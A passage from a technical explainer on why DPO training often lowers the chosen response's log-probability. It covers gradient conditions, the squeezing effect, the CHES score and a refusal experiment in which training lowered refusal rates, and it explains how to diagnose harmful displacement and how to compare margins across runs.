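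The first term is large when the chosen and rejected tokens have similar unembeddings. The second is large when already likely tokens lie in the direction of the movement. By the second theorem, the inner product $\langle W_z, W_c - W_r\rangle$ also determines which other tokens gain most.

A two-dimensional toy example shows how training can raise the probability of the wrong token. The first coordinate runs from negative to positive answers and the second measures emphasis, with "No" at (−1, 0), "Never" at (−2, 1) and "Yes" at (1, 0). If "No" is chosen and "Never" is rejected, $h$ moves in the direction (1, −1). The scores then change in proportion to +1 for "Yes", −1 for "No" and −3 for "Never". If their starting probabilities are 0.10, 0.85 and 0.05 respectively, their log-probabilities change in proportion to +1.9, −0.1 and −2.1. "Yes" gains because "Never" is a stronger refusal than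 "No", so moving away from "Never" moves $h$ towards "Yes". Razin and colleagues saw this shift in a real model, with a far larger drop for "No".

The example leaves out changes to the unembeddings, which push up the chosen token's probability. Yuan and colleagues prove that DPO must raise the chosen log-probability when the responses are single tokens, which appears to contradict Razin and colleagues' theory that it can fall. But the proof freezes the hidden embeddings and trains only the output layer, whereas in Razin and colleagues' theory the chosen token loses probability through changes to the hidden embeddings.

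For longer responses, the third theorem adds the hidden embeddings at every position. Inner products between positions in the chosen response and positions in the rejected response mostly push the chosen log-probability down, and those between positions within the chosen response mostly push it up. Each has a coefficient between −2 and 2, which depends on the model's next-token probabilities. The coefficients were mostly positive in the models and datasets that Razin and colleagues examined. Setting them all to one gives the centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, score:

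$$\text{CHES} = \langle H_c, H_r\rangle - \|H_c\|^2$$

Here $H_c$ is the sum of the hidden embeddings from which the model predicts each token of the chosen response, and $H_r$ is the same sum for the rejected response. The formula has the same form as the gradient condition, with summed embeddings in place of gradients. Computing it takes one pass of the model over the data and no training.

To test the score, Razin and colleagues ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by CHES, took five subsets of 512 pairs, from the lowest scores to the highest, and trained a separate model on each. In every model tested, the chosen log-probability fell more on subsets with higher scores. On the lowest-scoring subsets it rose. They ran the same test with edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one response into the other and which earlier researchers had linked to displacement. Neither edit distance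 nor the similarity of the two final hidden embeddings predicted the change in log-probability. The shared-word account probably still holds for near-identical pairs, which are likely to be rare in UltraFeedback.

Response length also affects CHES. For Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, more than 99% of the inner products between hidden embeddings of different responses were positive, so a long rejected response adds many positive terms to the score. In high-scoring pairs, the rejected response was often longer than the chosen one, while in low-scoring pairs it was often shorter. Razin and colleagues also define a length-normalized version for filtering data.

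### The KL argument

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, take a different approach and ask what the average implicit reward must be for responses sampled from the reference model. The answer follows directly from the definition of KL divergence:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\hat r(x,y)\big] = -\beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

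The two distributions appear in the opposite order from the penalty in the RLHF objective because the responses here come from the reference model. The divergence is positive whenever the two models differ, so the average reward of these responses falls below zero. In the three-response example, policy A's rewards average −0.120 when weighted by the reference model's probabilities, which corresponds to a divergence of 1.20 nats, the unit for natural logarithms.

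This applies to the chosen reward only if the chosen responses resemble samples from the reference model. The original DPO recipe roughly meets this condition when it fine-tunes the reference model on the chosen responses. An average chosen reward of −2 at a beta of 0.1 then means a divergence of about 20 nats. For a 200-token response, that is 0.1 nats per token, which makes a typical token about 10% less likely.

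Rafailov and colleagues illustrate the condition with Pythia 2.8B, trained to summarize Reddit posts. When they fine-tuned the model before DPO, both rewards fell while the margin grew. When they skipped that stage, the average reward showed little trend and the chosen reward stayed above zero. Later papers sometimes omit the condition. *MaPPO* (2025), which proposes a variant of DPO, summarizes the argument as showing that DPO inevitably lowers the likelihood of the chosen response. But Rafailov and colleagues point out that the identity alone forces down only the average reward over the reference model's samples.

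The identity also describes an average over fresh samples. A policy can memorize the chosen responses it trains on and raise their probability, so the argument is more reliable for held-out pairs. The identity would hold after any change to the policy, good or bad, so it constrains the totals but does not cause both rewards to fall.

Suppose the data is on-policy, so the reference model wrote both responses in every pair, and nobody filtered them. The argument then implies that the mean of the chosen and rejected rewards on held-out pairs estimates minus beta times the divergence. This mean has to fall as the policy moves away from the reference model, but the chosen reward can stay positive if the rejected reward is further below zero. Ai2's `rewards/average` metric is this mean.

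### Interference between training pairs

The one-step calculation extends to a batch of $N$ pairs. The chosen response of pair $i$ now responds to every pair's gradients:

$$\Delta \log \pi(y_c^{i} \mid x^{i}) \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} C_j\,\big\langle g_c^{i},\; g_c^{j} - g_r^{j}\big\rangle$$

In a batch of 32, pair $i$ supplies only one of the 32 terms. Even if that term is positive, small negative terms from the other 31 pairs can outweigh it.

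Kim and colleagues looked for this effect by comparing one training step on a single pair with one step on a whole dataset. They first worked out that, if training could move each response's probability independently, a response would gain probability whenever its win rate in the data exceeded the win rate implied by the policy's rewards. All rewards are zero at the start of a run, which implies a 50% win rate in every comparison, so a response that won its only comparison should gain probability.

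Training on a single pair raised the probability of the chosen response and lowered that of the rejected one. Most other responses hardly changed, although one similar in meaning to the chosen response also became more likely. After one step on the full dataset, many of the chosen responses had become less likely. Kim and colleagues attribute this partly to similarities in meaning between responses in different pairs, which seems plausible. The comparison shows that other pairs matter, but not which of their features cause the drop.

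Training pairs can interfere with each other when their preferences conflict. If a stock refusal is chosen for one prompt and rejected for others, the updates that raise its probability work against those that lower it. Razin and colleagues show that adding pairs can also lower a chosen response's probability when their preferences are unrelated to it. But they also found displacement when training on a single prompt, so interference can worsen the fall but isn't necessary for it.

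### The squeezing effect

The remaining explanation is the effect of training a model to make an already unlikely output even less likely. *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) calls this the squeezing effect.

Consider the choice of one token. The model converts scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates each score and divides by the total. A gradient step that lowers the log-probability of a rejected token also raises the score of every other token, by an amount proportional to its current probability. After the probabilities are made to add up to one again, the log-probability of any other token $i$ has changed by approximately

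$$\eta\,\Big(p_i + p_r - \sum_j p_j^2\Big)$$

where $p_r$ is the probability of the rejected token. Here are two invented cases, with the changes in units of the learning rate.

| Token | Probability | Change | Probability | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely alternative | 0.80 | +0.15 | 0.40 | +0.46 |
| Second alternative | 0.15 | −0.50 | 0.15 | +0.21 |
| Third alternative | 0.04 | −0.61 | 0.05 | +0.11 |
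| Rejected | 0.01 | −1.64 | 0.40 | −0.55 |

Pushing down a rejected token with a probability of 0.01 also lowers the second and third alternatives, so only the most likely alternative gains probability, whereas pushing down one with a probability of 0.40 raises all the alternatives. Ren and Sutherland prove that the rejected token always loses probability and the most likely alternative always gains it. They also find that the squeeze tends to be worse when the distribution is concentrated on few tokens and when the rejected token is less likely, but they describe these as trends rather than proven results.

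This matters most for off-policy data. If another model or a person wrote the pair, both responses may be unlikely under the policy. The rejected response is then a poor one to make even less likely, and doing so can also lower the probability of the chosen response.

Ren and Sutherland tested the idea on Pythia and Qwen1.5 models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, with 5,000 training pairs from each of two datasets. At intervals during training, they measured the probability of the chosen and rejected responses for 500 prompts, along with paraphrases and other variants. None of the tracked responses gained probability during DPO. The rejected response lost probability faster than its paraphrases, while the chosen response lost it more slowly than its paraphrases. This is what one would expect if DPO's direct pushes on the two responses still had an effect on top of a general decline.

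To find where the probability had gone, the study added up the log-probabilities of the most likely token at each position. Over eight epochs this total rose from −113 to −63. At each position the model saw the preceding words of the chosen response, not the most likely tokens selected so far, so these tokens don't form a response that the model would write. The rise shows that the model's next-token predictions became much more concentrated, but not which complete responses became more likely.

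In a further experiment, Ren and Sutherland fine-tuned the model on both the chosen and rejected responses before starting DPO, which made the rejected responses more likely. The probabilities of the other responses then fell more slowly during DPO. This is better evidence for the mechanism than the curves alone, because reducing the supposed cause weakened the effect.

Later work has found the same pattern elsewhere and refined the explanation. *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025) reports that on programming tasks, every tracked response became less likely under DPO, with the rejected responses and their variants falling most. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) distinguishes three effects. Both responses become less likely, probability concentrates on confident outputs, and responses that were already unlikely fall especially steeply, which the paper calls valley collapse. All three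 appeared when Pythia-410M was trained on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data.

*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), a study of models that take both images and text, attributes squeezing to rejected responses that are too easy. The loss on such a pair is small, but the factor $c$ doesn't shrink the gradient enough to stop training from lowering the rejected response's probability further. For example, when the margin reaches 3 at a beta of 0.1, the odds between the two responses have already shifted by a factor of $e^{30}$ relative to the reference model, but $c$ is still 0.05.

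*Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) analyses the same simplified setting in terms of curvature. It splits the gap between the model's probabilities and the target label into components. Ordinary training shrinks each component, fastest where the loss curves most sharply. Pushing a response's probability down reverses the sign, so those same components grow fastest. In tests with GPT-2 and Pythia-2.8B, an optimizer designed to counteract this growth kept the most confident responses from gaining probability, and the probability of the chosen responses rose.

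### Which explanations compete

Luo and colleagues treat "squeezing effect" and "likelihood displacement" as two names for one thing. Keeping them apart is clearer, because displacement is an observed fall in the chosen log-probability and squeezing is one possible cause. Several of the other explanations also address different questions. The form of the loss permits the fall, the KL identity limits the average reward, and the gradient condition gives the direction of a single small step. Embeddings, shared words and other pairs help explain why the gradients line up as they do.

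Researchers disagree about the role of fine-tuning before DPO. In the KL argument, fine-tuning on the chosen responses makes their reward fall, and the Pythia runs fit that. Ren and Sutherland also find a steeper decline after longer fine-tuning. But Razin and colleagues observed displacement even in models that had skipped this stage. Fine-tuning therefore appears to make a fall more likely but not to be necessary for it.

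The explanations also differ on where the lost probability goes. In the squeezing account, it goes to the outputs that were already most likely. In the embedding account, it goes to tokens that lie in the direction from the rejected token to the chosen one. Experiments with single-token responses can distinguish between the two accounts. In one set of Razin and colleagues' runs, the chosen token began with an average probability of 0.96, so it was the most likely alternative to the rejected token. Under the squeezing account, its probability should have risen, but it fell.

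Squeezing cannot occur with a pair of single-token responses if only the output layer changes. The upward push on the chosen token and the downward push on the rejected token act on the same scores, and their side effects on all the other scores cancel. The side effects stop cancelling once the two responses have diverged and the pushes act in different contexts. Squeezing is therefore a more plausible explanation of the fall in both rewards for long off-policy responses than for short ones. Ren and Sutherland acknowledge that the effect becomes more complicated with real sequences and with both pushes present. No one has a general account of which long responses gain probability, and Razin and colleagues leave that question open.

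### When the chosen reward should rise

The chosen reward should be expected to rise when the two responses in each pair are clearly different to the model, as it did in Razin and colleagues' low-CHES subsets. A rise is even more likely if the chosen responses are longer than the rejected ones, and if the reference model has not already trained on them, as in the Pythia runs without fine-tuning. Some variants of DPO are designed to raise the chosen reward by adding a term that directly rewards a higher chosen log-probability.

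Both rewards can also rise together when the chosen gradient is longer than the rejected one and the two are closely aligned. Yuan and colleagues observed this in some of their summarization runs. The margin still grows, but the policy becomes more likely to write the rejected responses too. If the training is meant to stop a model from producing certain text, this is worse than both rewards falling.

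The direction can change during a run, as it did in both Zephyr runs. The gradient condition plausibly explains this: the rejected gradient tends to grow as the rejected responses become less likely, so a pair that began in the first row of the gradient table can move to the second. It is harder to explain a chosen reward that falls from the first steps when the pairs are dissimilar and the reference model never trained on the chosen responses. In that case, it makes sense to look for rejected responses with very low log-probabilities under the reference model, and for text that is chosen under one prompt and rejected under another.

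## Deciding whether a falling chosen reward is harmful

When training makes both responses in a pair less likely, other responses gain the probability that the pair loses. Razin and colleagues call this displacement benign if the responses that gain are as good as the chosen one, such as paraphrases of it, and catastrophic if they are much worse, such as answers with the opposite meaning. The responses that gain are usually absent from the data, so you can't tell from the logged rewards which kind has occurred.

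A hypothetical example shows how complete this blind spot is. Suppose beta is 0.1 and a prompt has 100 good answers and 100 bad ones, each with a probability of 0.5% under the reference model. All other responses have a combined probability of about one in a million. The preference pairs compare every good answer with every bad one equally often.

| | Reference model | Benign case | Catastrophic case |
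|---|---|---|---|
| Ten of the good answers | 5% | 99% | 0.2% |
| The other ninety good answers | 45% | 0.9% | 1.8% |
| The bad answers | 50% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Text absent from the pairs | about 0% | about 0% | 97.9% |
| Average chosen reward | 0 | −0.32 | −0.32 |
| Average rejected reward | 0 | −0.62 | −0.62 |
| Average margin | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Reward accuracy | all ties | 100% | 100% |

In the benign case, the policy now concentrates its probability on ten of the hundred ways to give a good answer. The other ninety have become fifty times less likely, which makes the average chosen reward negative. All four logged numbers are the same in the benign and catastrophic cases, even though the policy gives a good answer 99% of the time in the benign case and 2% of the time in the catastrophic one.

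The probability of one particular long response also has almost no direct effect on what users see. In the worked pair from the section on computing the rewards, the chosen log-probability fell from −120 to −126, so the probability of that exact text fell from about $10^{-52}$ to about $10^{-55}$. The model would practically never write it at either probability. The quality of what users see depends on the combined probability of all the good answers.

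### Single-token training, where "No" could give way to "Yes"

When answers are one token long, researchers can track every response the model could give. Razin and colleagues used prompts that ask a model whether it would make a given statement. After brief fine-tuning on one-token answers, they trained three models with DPO on a single prompt for 100 steps, with a beta of 0.1. They repeated this for ten prompts per setting and reported only the runs in which the loss fell throughout. The table shows three of the settings, with gains measured from the start of DPO.

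| Model | Chosen over rejected | Largest drop in the chosen token | Main gain after 5 steps | Main gain after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 to 0.01 | "Yes", +0.40 | other forms of "no", +0.84 |
| Gemma-2B | "No" over "Never" | 0.65 to 0.44 | "No", +0.82 | "No", +0.84 |
| Llama-3-8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 to 0.03 | "Yes", +0.53 | other forms of "yes", +0.97 |

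The catastrophic case occurred early in the OLMo runs. After five steps of training the model to prefer "No" to "Never", "Yes" was among the three tokens that had gained the most probability in all eight reported runs. By step 25 it no longer was, and most of the probability had moved to "no" with a space in front, a separate token with the same meaning. The loss fell throughout, but a developer who stopped at step 5 would have had a much worse model than one who continued to step 25.

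Llama-3-8B had the steepest drop of the three, but the drop was harmless because nearly all the probability went to "yes" with different capitalization or a leading space. The size of a drop is therefore a poor guide to its harm. Gemma's chosen token ended far more likely than it began. The table still lists a drop for Gemma because Razin and colleagues measured the largest drop between any two steps, which need not include the first or the last.

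The shift to "Yes" also depended on the model's earlier training. Without the preliminary fine-tuning, it disappeared in OLMo-1B but appeared in Gemma-2B, where "Yes" gained 0.40 on average in seven of ten runs after five steps. The shift had again disappeared by step 25. These runs show that catastrophic displacement can happen in the simplest possible setting, but not that it usually happens or lasts.

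### Training to refuse that lowered refusals

Razin and colleagues' second experiment is closer to ordinary practice. They took two chat models that already refused most unsafe requests, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and tried to make them refuse more. Each model wrote two responses to each prompt from SORRY-Bench, a collection of requests that a model should refuse, and a judge model labelled the responses as refusals or non-refusals. If only one response was a refusal, it was the preferred one. If both had the same label, a reward model chose between them, and choosing at random gave similar results.

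After one epoch of DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts dropped from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama. The drops on unseen prompts were similar. No pair in the data had a non-refusal labeled as preferred over a refusal, so the labels can't explain the drops. For some prompts, the original model had written two refusals, but the trained model complied.

The likely cause is that both responses were refusals in more than 70% of the pairs. Such a pair teaches the model to prefer one refusal to another, much like a pair that favors "No" over "Never". Razin and colleagues then trained separately on the pairs with two refusals and on the pairs with two non-refusals. Training on either subset lowered the chosen log-probability and the refusal rate. When they used human-labelled pairs with one refusal and one non-refusal, the chosen log-probability rose and the refusal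 rate did not drop.

The learning rate was unusually high, at 5e-6. This was the largest of five candidates that still reduced the loss over the epoch, and ten times the rate of the three-epoch Zephyr run. With about 370 training prompts in batches of 32, the epoch had about 12 updates. Training on the human-labelled pairs used a lower rate of 1e-6, which makes that comparison less controlled. A lower rate might have preserved more refusals, but the experiment shows that the loss can improve while the behaviour it is meant to teach gets much worse.

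In the CHES experiment, the chosen log-probability fell further on pairs with higher similarity scores, and the results were similar on AlpacaFarm, a set of human preferences. The experiment measured the size of the fall but not which responses became more likely instead, so it doesn't show whether the fall was harmful. In the refusal data, however, pairs with two responses of the same kind tended to have higher length-normalized scores than mixed pairs, so there the score helped identify the pairs that caused the harm.

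### Evidence from newer models

These results date from October 2024, and the largest model had 8 billion parameters. No one seems to have published a repeat of the refusal experiment on a model released since. The chosen reward still commonly falls, though. *ACPO* (2026) reports that during DPO training of an image-and-text model, the chosen reward rose briefly and then declined steadily, as it did in the Zephyr runs.

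The most direct counter-evidence comes from programming. In *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on pairs in which the chosen program passed its tests and the rejected one failed. They ran DPO several times from the same starting point, changing only the model that wrote the rejected programs. They measured log-probabilities on 512 fixed prompts and success on 5,000 unseen problems.

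| Writer of the rejected programs | Average change in chosen log-probability | Pairs in which chosen held and rejected fell | Problems solved before DPO but not after | Sampled programs that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B model | −6.7 | 11.7% | 262 | 62.5% |
| The starting policy itself | −6.8 | 5.3% | 288 | 58.2% |
| Original 14B model | −8.2 | 9.6% | 299 | 59.6% |
| 7B model | −8.8 | 12.3% | 215 | 61.6% |
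| 3B model | −10.2 | 12.5% | 247 | 62.6% |
| 1.5B model | −10.9 | 7.8% | 324 | 62.0% |

The chosen log-probability fell in every run, and the size of the fall was almost unrelated to the improvement, with a correlation of 0.02. The runs in the first two rows had nearly the same fall, but their success rates differ by more than four percentage points. The run with the largest fall did better than further fine-tuning on the chosen programs alone, which reached 60.9%.

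The share of pairs whose chosen response kept its probability was more informative. When this share was higher, the model tended to lose fewer of the problems it could already solve (correlation −0.72). This pattern comes from a handful of runs, and Cai and colleagues present it as descriptive.

Deliberately raising this share did not reliably help. In *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) propose rescaling the two gradients so that the rejected reward falls and the chosen reward doesn't. When Cai and colleagues applied this to the run with rejected programs from the 3B model, the share of pairs with this pattern rose from 12.5% to 18.6%, but the success rate with one program per problem stayed at 64.3%. Chen and colleagues found gains on several benchmarks, but they also call the pattern "not universally optimal".

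Results from general instruction tuning also support the view that a falling chosen reward is often harmless. The three-epoch Zephyr model ended with a chosen reward of −4.5 and still ranked first among chat models of its size. Razin and colleagues acknowledge that displacement may often be benign in such training, in which case it needs no remedy. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) cites a comparison by Li in which none of 20 DPO variants beat the original after correction for the number of comparisons. If preventing the fall brought large benefits everywhere, at least one variant designed to prevent it would probably have beaten the original.

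The programming results and the refusal results are compatible. Cai and colleagues' pairs always contained one working and one failing program, whereas most of the refusal pairs contained two refusals. The experiments also differed in where lost probability could go. Llama-3-8B-Instruct already failed to refuse about a quarter of the unsafe requests, so probability lost by refusals could move to harmful answers. An ordinary question has many acceptable answers, so probability lost by one is more likely to move to another. A moderate fall in the chosen reward is therefore weak evidence of harm in general instruction tuning, but it is worth checking whenever the answers divide into two opposed kinds, as with refusals, yes-or-no judgements and factual claims.

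### Splitting the pairs by direction

The average chosen reward can combine very different pairs, so it is useful to first check the signs of the two rewards in each pair. Training software usually logs only averages, but computing the rewards for a few hundred pairs takes little time. Chen and colleagues distinguish three ways a margin can grow, shown in the first three rows below. The last row covers pairs that training has moved the wrong way.

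| Chosen response | Rejected response | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Held or rose | Fell | Usually nothing, unless samples look worse |
| Fell | Fell further | Which responses gained the lost probability |
| Rose further | Rose | Whether the rejected text is something the model must not write |
| Lost ground to the rejected one | Gained ground on the chosen one | Swapped labels, or pairs that conflict with this one |

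A large second group is normal. In the six standard DPO runs of the programming experiment, the first group made up at most 12.5% of the pairs, even when the model improved. The kinds of pairs in the second group are more revealing than its size. If each response is labelled by kind, such as refusal or compliance, pairs whose two responses are of the same kind can be compared with mixed pairs. If the chosen reward falls mainly in the same-kind pairs, their prompts are the first to examine. A judge model or a careful reader can do this labelling, which reveals the pattern behind the refusal result without requiring embeddings.

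### Scoring probe responses

A probe response is a response of known quality that does not appear in the preference pairs. For an unsafe request, the probes might be two refusals in new wording and two compliant answers. Comparing their log-probabilities under the starting model and the trained model shows which of them became more likely.

How much good probes fall relative to bad ones matters more than whether either falls. The studies of squeezing found that every tracked response can lose probability during DPO, including good ones. If good probes fall by 5 and bad ones by 20, the model has moved in the right direction, judging by the probes. If the numbers are reversed, the displacement is probably harmful, even if the margin on the training pairs is large.

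Probe results in *Gradient-Gated DPO* show that the margin can grow equally under two methods while other log-probabilities change very differently. The paper compared its own method with IPO on Pythia-410M. IPO is a DPO variant that aims for a fixed margin, and the paper's method weakens the push on rejected responses that are already unlikely. The gap between chosen and rejected log-probabilities grew by 8.48 under both, but the log-probability of unrelated responses fell by 7.82 under IPO and by 1.42 under the paper's method. Under standard DPO, the gap grew by 14.45, while the log-probability fell by 11.90 for chosen responses and by 27.55 for unrelated ones. These figures don't show harm by themselves, since a model should give little probability to unrelated text.

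Short probes are often better than full responses. The probability of an opening such as "I can't help" is the total probability of every response that begins with those words, so it covers many refusals at once and is large enough to affect what the model writes. A matching probe for compliance could be "Sure, here is". However, probes cover only the outcomes someone thought of. In the catastrophic case of the opening example, neither good nor bad answers gained probability, and only the model's own output would have shown what did.

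### Sampling before and after training

The decisive check is to compare the starting model's and the trained model's answers to the same prompts, using the same sampling settings. Training prompts come first because displacement acts on them directly, and unseen prompts then show whether the change has spread. The most useful cases to read are those where a good answer became a bad one. It also helps to look for repetition, because *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis on how training changes a model's outputs, links the squeezing effect to models that repeat themselves.

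Sampling can also show that the model's behavior has not changed. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes using DPO to teach a small Brazilian-Portuguese model to refuse harmful requests. In one attempt the training metrics were nearly perfect, but the model refused none of 16 unseen harmful requests. The paper explains that the margin compares two fixed texts, whereas the first token the model chooses largely determines whether it refuses.

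Small samples can produce false alarms. With ten prompts, one changed answer moves the refusal rate by ten points. *Phantom Gains* (2026), a study of models trained on their own outputs, found a ten-point fall in refusals on ten prompts, but the fall did not hold up on 50. Even with 50 prompts and four responses to each, three repeats of the test on the same stored models gave changes of −1.5, −11.5 and −0.5 points. If the refusal rate is near 75% and each prompt gets one response, the standard error of a before-and-after difference is about 19 points for 10 prompts, 9 for 50 and 3 for 370. Llama's 41-point drop on about 370 prompts is therefore far too large to be chance, but a 5-point drop on 50 prompts could easily be.

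Something other than displacement can also cause a real drop in quality. In *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026), DPO on human preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, lowered the overall refusal rates of two versions of a model by 9.1 and 6.8 points. People who compare chatbots may prefer answers to refusals, in which case the model learned the preference in its labels. Counting the pairs that prefer a compliant answer to a refusal helps to tell the two causes apart. If there are many, the labels are the first cause to consider, but if there are none, as in Razin and colleagues' data, displacement is much more likely.

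## Reading the size of the margin and comparing runs

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the predicted probability that a labeller prefers the chosen response is $\sigma(\text{margin})$. A margin of 0.5 corresponds to 62%, 1.5 to 82% and 5 to 99.3%. If the implicit rewards matched the labellers' preferences, about 82 of 100 labellers would pick the chosen response in a pair with a margin of 1.5. Developers can test that prediction, and they have good reason to expect it to fail late in a run.

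### Checking the prediction against labellers

The test needs held-out pairs, ideally with votes from several annotators. For each pair, it measures the share of votes that went to the response with the higher implicit reward. It then groups the pairs by the absolute size of the margin and compares the average vote share in each group with the predicted probability. With one label per pair, this average is the share of pairs in the group whose label agrees with the rewards. Grouping by the signed margin doesn't work in that case, because every pair with a positive margin counts as correct by definition.

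Suppose 200 held-out pairs have absolute margins close to 1.5, and the labels agree with the rewards in 65% of them. The standard error is about 3.4 percentage points, so chance doesn't explain the gap between 65% and the 82% agreement predicted by a margin of 1.5. An agreement of 65% corresponds to a margin of 0.62, so these margins are too large by a factor of about 2.4. If other groups show a similar factor, dividing every margin by 2.4 corrects the predictions and leaves reward accuracy unchanged.

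The log alone is sometimes enough to show overconfidence. The three-epoch Zephyr run ended with an average evaluation margin of 3.79 and an evaluation loss of 0.752. Multiplying every margin by zero would lower the loss to 0.693, and a multiplier slightly above zero would lower it further because the average margin is positive. The best multiplier is therefore between zero and one, which means the logged margins were too large. The same reasoning applies to any run with a positive average margin and a held-out loss above 0.693.

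Published comparisons of DPO margins with annotator agreement are hard to find, so no typical correction factor is available. Any such factor would also depend on who labelled the pairs. In *What Is Missing* (Stranges and Yang, 2026), a language model that scored responses from 1 to 10 gave both responses the same score in 42.78% of pairs. If a developer broke such ties at random to build a dataset, the correct margin for those pairs would be zero.

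### Why single labels push the margin up

Suppose many people label the same pair and a share $q$ of them prefer the first response. The average loss for the pair is

$$-q \log \sigma(m) - (1-q)\log \sigma(-m)$$

where $m$ is the margin in favour of the first response. The minimum is at $m = \log\frac{q}{1-q}$, which is 0.41 for 60% agreement, 1.39 for 80% and 2.94 for 95%. When agreement is 100%, there is no minimum, and a larger margin always lowers the loss.

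A pair with a single label always has 100% agreement. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) base their criticism of DPO on this point in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. Even with three labellers, if 80% of people prefer one response, the labels will be unanimous about half the time. Fitting unanimous labels exactly requires an infinite margin, which drives the probability of the rejected response to zero whatever the value of beta, so the penalty for leaving the reference model no longer has any effect.

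They confirmed this in a small simulation with three possible responses and one label for each of the three pairings, in which one response won both of its comparisons. After 18,000 training steps, DPO had put all the probability on that response at every strength of regularization they tried. Language models are less extreme, because a run stops long before the margins become infinite and because conflicting labels on similar prompts limit how far the margins grow. But the margins still tend to grow with training. In the three-epoch Zephyr run, the evaluation margin kept growing long after most of the improvement in accuracy. Late in a run, the margin therefore reflects the amount of training at least as much as how strongly anyone preferred one response to the other.

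Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues propose identity preference optimization (IPO) as a remedy. It replaces the DPO loss with a squared distance from a fixed target:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \Big(h - \frac{1}{2\tau}\Big)^2$$

Here $h$ is the chosen log-ratio minus the rejected one, and $\tau$ plays the role of beta. With $\tau = 0.1$, the target for $h$ is 5 nats. Multiplying the target by $\tau$ gives a reward margin of 0.5, whatever the value of $\tau$. The loss rises when $h$ exceeds the target.

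The sigmoid doesn't convert an IPO margin into a probability. If a prompt has only two responses and a share $q$ of many labellers prefers the first, the IPO loss is lowest at a margin of $q - 0.5$. Agreement of 80% gives a margin of 0.3 under IPO and 1.39 under DPO. IPO's fixed target applies only to the gap between the two responses' rewards. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that IPO doesn't keep the probability of either response close to its reference value, so both rewards can fall while the margin stays at its target.

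### Converting margins between runs

A logged margin scales with beta, as the rewards do. If the chosen log-ratio rises by 15 nats relative to the rejected one, the margin is 1.5 at a beta of 0.1 and 0.15 at a beta of 0.01. Dividing each margin by its beta recovers the 15 nats.

Logged margins can mislead when runs use different betas, as the two Zephyr runs show. The three-epoch run ended with a margin of 3.79 at a beta of 0.1, and the one-epoch run ended with 0.66 at a beta that was apparently 0.01. Dividing by beta gives about 38 and 66 nats, so the one-epoch run separated its chosen and rejected responses further despite its smaller logged margin. Nats are the better unit for how much the policy has changed, but the logged margin is the right one for predicted preferences, which are 98% and 66% at these two averages.

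Papers and libraries use beta differently, which can cause errors when comparing runs. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) multiplies the KL penalty by $1/\beta$, so its beta of 10 corresponds to 0.1 in the usual notation. Hugging Face's TRL library sets IPO's $\tau$ through its `beta` parameter. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) write the IPO loss with a target margin of 1 instead of 0.5, which doubles the target in nats at the same beta.

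Response length also affects the margin, because a log-ratio is a sum over tokens. Suppose training makes every chosen token 0.02 nats more likely and every rejected token 0.05 nats less likely. With a beta of 0.1, the margin is 0.7 for a pair of 100-token responses and 2.8 for a pair of 400-token responses. The change per token is the same, but the predicted probability that the chosen response is preferred is 67% for the shorter pair and 94% for the longer one. Runs on long responses therefore tend to have larger margins than runs on short ones.

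SimPO, a variant of DPO that Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, introduced, changes the reward itself. It divides the log-probability by the number of tokens $n$ and drops the reference model:

$$\hat r_{\text{SimPO}}(x,y) = \frac{\beta}{n} \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

The loss also subtracts a target margin $\gamma$ (gamma) before applying the sigmoid. Meng and colleagues recommend a beta between 2.0 and 2.5 and a gamma between 0.5 and 1.5.

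The table shows several losses applied to the worked pair with log-ratios −6 and −21 from the section on computing the rewards. The chosen response is assumed to have 100 tokens and the rejected one 120. In the table, $\ell$ is a response's log-ratio and $m$ is the margin.

| Loss and settings | Reward | Loss formula | Margin | Loss for the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, $\beta = 0.1$ | $\beta\ell$ | $-\log\sigma(m)$ | 1.5 | 0.20 |
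| DPO, $\beta = 0.01$ | $\beta\ell$ | $-\log\sigma(m)$ | 0.15 | 0.62 |
| Hinge, $\beta = 0.1$ | $\beta\ell$ | $\max(0,\, 1-m)$ | 1.5 | 0 |
| IPO, $\tau = 0.1$ | $\tau\ell$ | $\big((m-0.5)/\tau\big)^2$ | 1.5 | 100 |
| SimPO, $\beta = 2$, $\gamma = 1$ | $\frac{\beta}{n}\log\pi_\theta$ | $-\log\sigma(m-\gamma)$ | −0.25 | 1.50 |

The policy is the same in every row. Under the hinge loss, the pair has no further effect on training. Under IPO, the margin is above its target, so training would shrink it. SimPO counts the pair as an error because the policy's average log-probability is −1.26 nats per token for the chosen response and −1.13 for the rejected one. Before training, the IPO loss at $\tau = 0.1$ is 25, and SimPO's margin depends on the untrained model, so the check for a starting loss of 0.693 applies to neither.

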